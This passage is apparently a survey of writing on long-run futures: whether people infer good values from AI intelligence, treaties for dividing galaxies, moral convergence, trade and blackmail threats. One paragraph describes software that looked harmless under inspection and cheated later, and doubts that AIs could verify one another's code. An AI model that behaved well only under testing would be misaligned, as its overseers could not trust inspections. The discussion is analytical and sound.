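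This would be reasonable if they meant only that it would understand moral rules better. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. Participants expected intelligence to increase both. When asked directly how the breakthrough would change OmegaAI, they expected competence to rise by an average of 1.25 standard deviations and motivation by 0.92.

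In one study, greater intelligence made people trust the AI much more but had no clear effect on their trust in Tom. Their views about danger were less consistent. When asked directly, they expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

Myers and Everett don't assume the orthogonality thesis, and they accept that today's more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions more closely. But they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who infer good values from intelligence may therefore be roughly right about today's models for the wrong reason, and could badly misjudge an equally capable model whose developer had skipped that training.

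## Rivals who deliberate and bargain: agreement, convergence and trade

The powers that could settle space may be able to avoid a race by making a deal while they still live around one star. They could agree on who gets which galaxies, or agree that nobody launches until they have worked out what to do with the galaxies. The deal could turn out well even if the strongest power has bad values and intelligence brings no moral insight, but only if the powers keep to it and at least some of them want something good.

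### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is an example. Early farmers ate worse and were ill more often than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming. Nobody chose this, and nobody could have, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents.

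An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition. A future can also include competition without being evolutionary, since firms can compete under rules that somebody designed for a purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied still counts as chosen if the main powers would have accepted it beforehand. For example, Hanson's scenario of burning the cosmic commons is an evolutionary future, while a treaty that divides the galaxies by lot is a chosen one.

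Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or defences so good that each power can ignore its rivals. If all three are missing, competition decides. This gives a lower limit on the probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

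The paper doesn't put numbers on these factors. Someone who gives each one 50 per cent must accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get that minimum below 1 per cent with three equal factors, she would have to be about 79 per cent sure at each step that the safeguard will appear. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The formula also assumes that humanity survives.

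In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how uncontrolled competition might go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. He doesn't predict this, but he wants to weaken people's confidence that evolution leads to better things. If such outcomes are the default, he argues, a civilisation can avoid them only by controlling its own evolution, which means changing the conditions that decide who thrives. For instance, it could fine colonies that launched too early, so that colonists who spent time on music or philosophy would no longer fall behind. Bostrom thinks this requires a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

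### One government, or a treaty?

A world government could form voluntarily if countries gradually gave up power to international bodies. These bodies are weak now. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it thinks are building weapons, but it can't use force. Assadi adds that the push might come from a movement nobody has heard of yet. In the year 600, someone wondering who would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

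The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar burst of growth might raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95 per cent, which could be enough for it to conquer everyone else. But several countries might grow this quickly at the same time, and a poor country with the right weapons can still resist a rich one. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

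No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time that remains. It would also struggle to govern colonies that take millions of years to answer a message, so it would probably have to build its rules into the probes.

Separate powers can sometimes cooperate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced these rules themselves. Governments have also worked together to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

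Agreements between great powers are harder, for two reasons that political scientists use to explain wars. One is hidden information. If two countries agreed that one had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 without fighting. But a country often can't prove how strong it is without revealing something that helps its enemy. The other reason is commitment, since the stronger country might take its 60 per cent, grow stronger, and come back for the rest.

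Technology might help with both. Assadi mentions reliable lie detectors, deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. Something like a treaty bot would be especially useful in space, because no ship can catch an equally fast probe that has already left. Each power would want its rivals' probes to carry software that made the probes stop at the agreed border.

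That software would be hard to trust. In a 2015 contest for deceptive computer programs, entrants had to write one that cheated in an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program looked harmless in testing but later accepted objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts it, because if such AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read than our brains are for us.

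### Thinking before competing

A treaty might also give the powers time to decide what they want. Christiano would like to separate deliberation from competition as far as possible. Deliberation here means working out what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting. When people do both at once, they gain an advantage by becoming the kind of people who win and by adopting the ideas that spread best, so they may end up with values they would never have reached through deliberation alone.

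One solution is for everyone to stop competing while they think, but that is hard to arrange. Another is for people to deliberate somewhere safe while AIs compete on their behalf and gather influence for them to use later. The result then needn't depend on who is ahead, provided the AIs are loyal and can protect their owners.

Persuasion makes this separation hard to maintain. Suppose Alice and Bob want to learn from each other but also compete for the same resources. Alice can't easily tell whether Bob's AI is giving her a good argument or manipulating her. A commenter fears that small groups who trust one another could still think well together, but that no outsiders would believe their conclusions.

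Some competition may also be useful. Participants in the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition* consider whether competition weeds out groups that deliberate badly. If only a few groups go wrong, the rest can carry on without them. But if nearly every group would eventually go wrong when left alone, progress may depend on competition. One participant sees little evidence that permanent decline would be common, but suggests that the other may expect it to be a much bigger problem in a world where everyone has secure property and a good life. No such world has existed, so we can't settle the question by looking at history.

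### What restraint would cost

Since locusts would never agree to stop burning resources, Carlsmith thinks others would have to prevent anyone from creating them or stop them from growing. That could mean limits on reproduction, economic growth, new technology, armies and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

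He warns that people who call for such control tend to imagine the best version of it. They might instead get a tyranny, or something like a guild that keeps out newcomers and has no reason to improve. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. If such a government also stopped moral debate, it would keep whatever mistakes it started with.

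Much depends on how narrow the restrictions can be. Someone at Carlsmith's talk suggested allowing all values except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem is smaller if only a few kinds of agent are dangerous, but he would want to check other kinds too, such as agents who gain an advantage by causing suffering. Even a narrow ban could require intrusive inspections, because a single launch might be enough to spread locusts through space.

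Another listener asked about aliens, who might defeat a civilisation that had made itself less competitive. Carlsmith accepted the point but guessed that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. A commenter was more hopeful about government, arguing that although people have failed at it for thousands of years, that isn't long, and they had poor tools.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a lot of restraint, at least on locusts. A temporary ban on launches seems easier to justify than permanent control of growth or reproduction, because people can lift a ban later but can't call back a probe once a locust has launched it. But whoever was strong enough to enforce the ban might refuse to lift it.

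### Would the rivals come to agree?

If the powers had time to think, they might all come to want the same thing, leaving them little to bargain over. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Such a future could still be likely if people aimed for it, just as engineers build plenty of aeroplanes even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

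For most people to aim at the best future, three conditions have to hold:

- Agreement is widespread, so most people with power reach the same moral view.
- It is accurate, so the view they reach is correct.
- It is motivating, so they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be.

The last condition is more demanding than it sounds. A woman who devotes her life to helping the poor doesn't meet it if she would carry on after learning that something else mattered more. If all three conditions held, even a dictator would have a good chance of bringing about an excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect them to hold, though a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay did.

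People already agree a lot, but mostly about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support a new hospital. They would disagree far more if they could design minds from scratch. The first might want minds in constant bliss with almost no desires, which the second could consider nearly worthless.

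People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity to walkers who have gone only a few steps from the same starting point. Two walkers whose directions differ by 5 degrees are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles. Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

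Past moral progress is limited evidence too, even if Huemer is right that it was real. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and organising on their own behalf. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

Superintelligent advisers could correct many factual and logical mistakes, but people might not ask them the right questions or follow their advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. And if you learned that years of reflection would convince you to give the money for your partner's birthday present to strangers, you might still buy the present.

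Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but some selfish wants have no limit. A person could want ever more copies of herself, or more galaxies than her rival owns. Billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view may be so strange that people would refuse to act on it or would avoid learning it. If realism is false, nothing ensures that different people will reach the same view through reflection. Even two utilitarians who wanted to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which experience is best, out of a vast range that nobody has ever had, and on what kind of brain produces it most efficiently.

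This is a good reason to doubt that people will agree exactly, but it implies that most of the possible value would be lost only if small disagreements matter a great deal. If two utilitarians each rated the other's favourite experience 99 per cent as good as their own, they could ignore the difference, but if they rated it 1 per cent as good, each would think the other was wasting nearly every galaxy.

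### What trade could achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a world where only some people, perhaps a small minority, find the right view and act on it. Those people could trade with everyone else. In a moral trade, at least one side wants to make the world better by its own standards. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob hates litter, Bob can start recycling in exchange for Annie's promise to stop littering.

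Suppose two groups divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. The Homebodies want a happy and beautiful Milky Way and don't mind what happens elsewhere. The Utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible, so every galaxy is worth the same to them. The Milky Way happens to be in the Utilitarians' half. In the last two rows of the table, Monument-builders replace the Homebodies. The Monument-builders want to fill every galaxy with monuments and don't care about happy lives. Monuments are worth nothing to the Utilitarians.

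| Situation | How much of what they want the other group gets | How much of what they want the Utilitarians get |
|---|---|---|
| Homebodies and Utilitarians don't trade | 0% | 50% |
| Homebodies swap all their galaxies for the Milky Way | 100% | 99.999999995% |
| Monument-builders and Utilitarians each keep their half | 50% | 50% |
| They share every galaxy and each get 80% of its full value | 80% | 80% |

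The first trade gives both groups almost everything they want, and their starting shares hardly matter. If the Utilitarians had owned only the Milky Way, they could still have swapped it for every other galaxy, as long as nobody else made an offer. Groups can also trade because they want different kinds of star, or because they differ in patience or attitude to risk.

The Monument-builders and the Utilitarians can't gain by swapping galaxies, since both want all of them. They can gain only by finding a use for a galaxy that suits both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society that is both blissful and wise. But if each view's best use of a galaxy is very specific, a mixture may be worth little to either side. Similar views can even make trade harder. Two people who want to fill space with worship of different gods have less to offer each other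 than either has to offer an environmentalist.

This matters for a present-day dispute, described in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, between people who think a great future must be recognisably human and people who want successors very unlike us. The thread raises the possibility of a compromise. If the first group would be content with a human Milky Way, both sides could get nearly everything they want. But if that group wants every galaxy to be human, it is in the same position as the Monument-builders.

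Even when most people are easily satisfied, several groups may compete for the galaxies that the majority don't need. Suppose easily satisfied people hold 90 per cent of the galaxies, people who want everything for the right reasons hold 1 per cent, and people who want everything for other reasons hold 9 per cent. If the two ambitious groups buy up the spare galaxies in proportion to their existing shares, the group with the right values ends up with about 10 per cent. That is ten times what it started with, but 90 per cent still goes to other uses. The ratio matches a rough guess by MacAskill and Moorhouse that altruists might be about ten times as common among people who want everything as in the whole population.

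MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. The arguments in the essay first raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and he later settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

### How threats spoil the bargain

Suppose the Monument-builders threaten to fill 1 per cent of their galaxies, or 100 million, with suffering minds unless the Utilitarians give them more. If the Utilitarians think a galaxy of suffering is ten times as bad as a happy galaxy is good, they would give up as many as a billion galaxies, a tenth of everything they own, to prevent this. If they refuse and the Monument-builders carry out the threat, the Utilitarians lose just as much by their own standards. If they think suffering is a hundred times as bad, those 100 million galaxies would cancel out all 10 billion of their happy ones.

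The Monument-builders would lose 1 per cent of their monuments by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, so the Utilitarians might not believe them. But the same technology that makes treaties binding could let a blackmailer commit to a threat. The Utilitarians could commit never to give in. If they did so first and everyone knew, there would be no reason to threaten them. If each side committed itself before learning what the other had done, the suffering would happen even though neither side wanted it.

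MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could make them more likely. They expect people with good values to be less willing to make threats, so such people might lose most of their resources to blackmail even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse also aren't sure that every group would accept laws against blackmail.

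The harm a few such threats would do depends on which moral view is correct. On some views, value has a ceiling, beyond which more good things add nothing. The table gives their judgement of whether trade would lead to a future with most of the possible value.

| Correct moral view | Some groups carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, good and bad offset each other, and bad doesn't count for much more | Likely | Likely |
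| The same, but bad counts for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Good has a ceiling, and bad counts separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling, and bad doesn't count for much more | Uncertain | Unlikely, unless different groups can share resources well |
| No ceiling, and bad counts for much more | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless different groups can share resources well |

The third row is the least intuitive. If good and bad count separately, a large enough universe could already contain so much good that more would add no value, yet still get worse with every act of cruelty. Extra happiness elsewhere wouldn't make up for the cruelty.

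MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice. They also think every easily satisfied view should get the small share it needs. In the example, giving the Homebodies their galaxy takes one part in 20 billion.

### Who bargains, and when

Trade can't advance a moral view that none of the bargainers hold. If one person in a thousand holds the correct view, a randomly chosen group of ten leaders has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one. So a world government could make an agreement enforceable but leave very few people to negotiate it. Democracy doesn't completely solve this, because a majority could ban something that it has no use for but that a minority values highly.

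The timing of the bargain also matters. Today most people would probably be content with a tiny fraction of the galaxies, which leaves plenty to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many more people may want as much as they can get once they have become immensely rich or have reflected with the help of superintelligent advisers. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal, because the reflection that improves people's values could also make them harder to satisfy. The powers could agree on some terms early, such as a modest share for everyone and a ban on threats, and assign most of the galaxies later.

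Someone who expects no agreement might decide to seize as much power as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that an ordinary person would achieve little this way. Even if she started with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold, she would have only a ten-millionth. They think she would do more good by acting as if people, AIs and aliens might largely come to agree, because in that case the future is worth much more and she can help to protect it. This reply is much weaker for a government or company that already has a fifth of the world's power and could hope to get all of it, and a treaty on settling space would most need the agreement of such actors.
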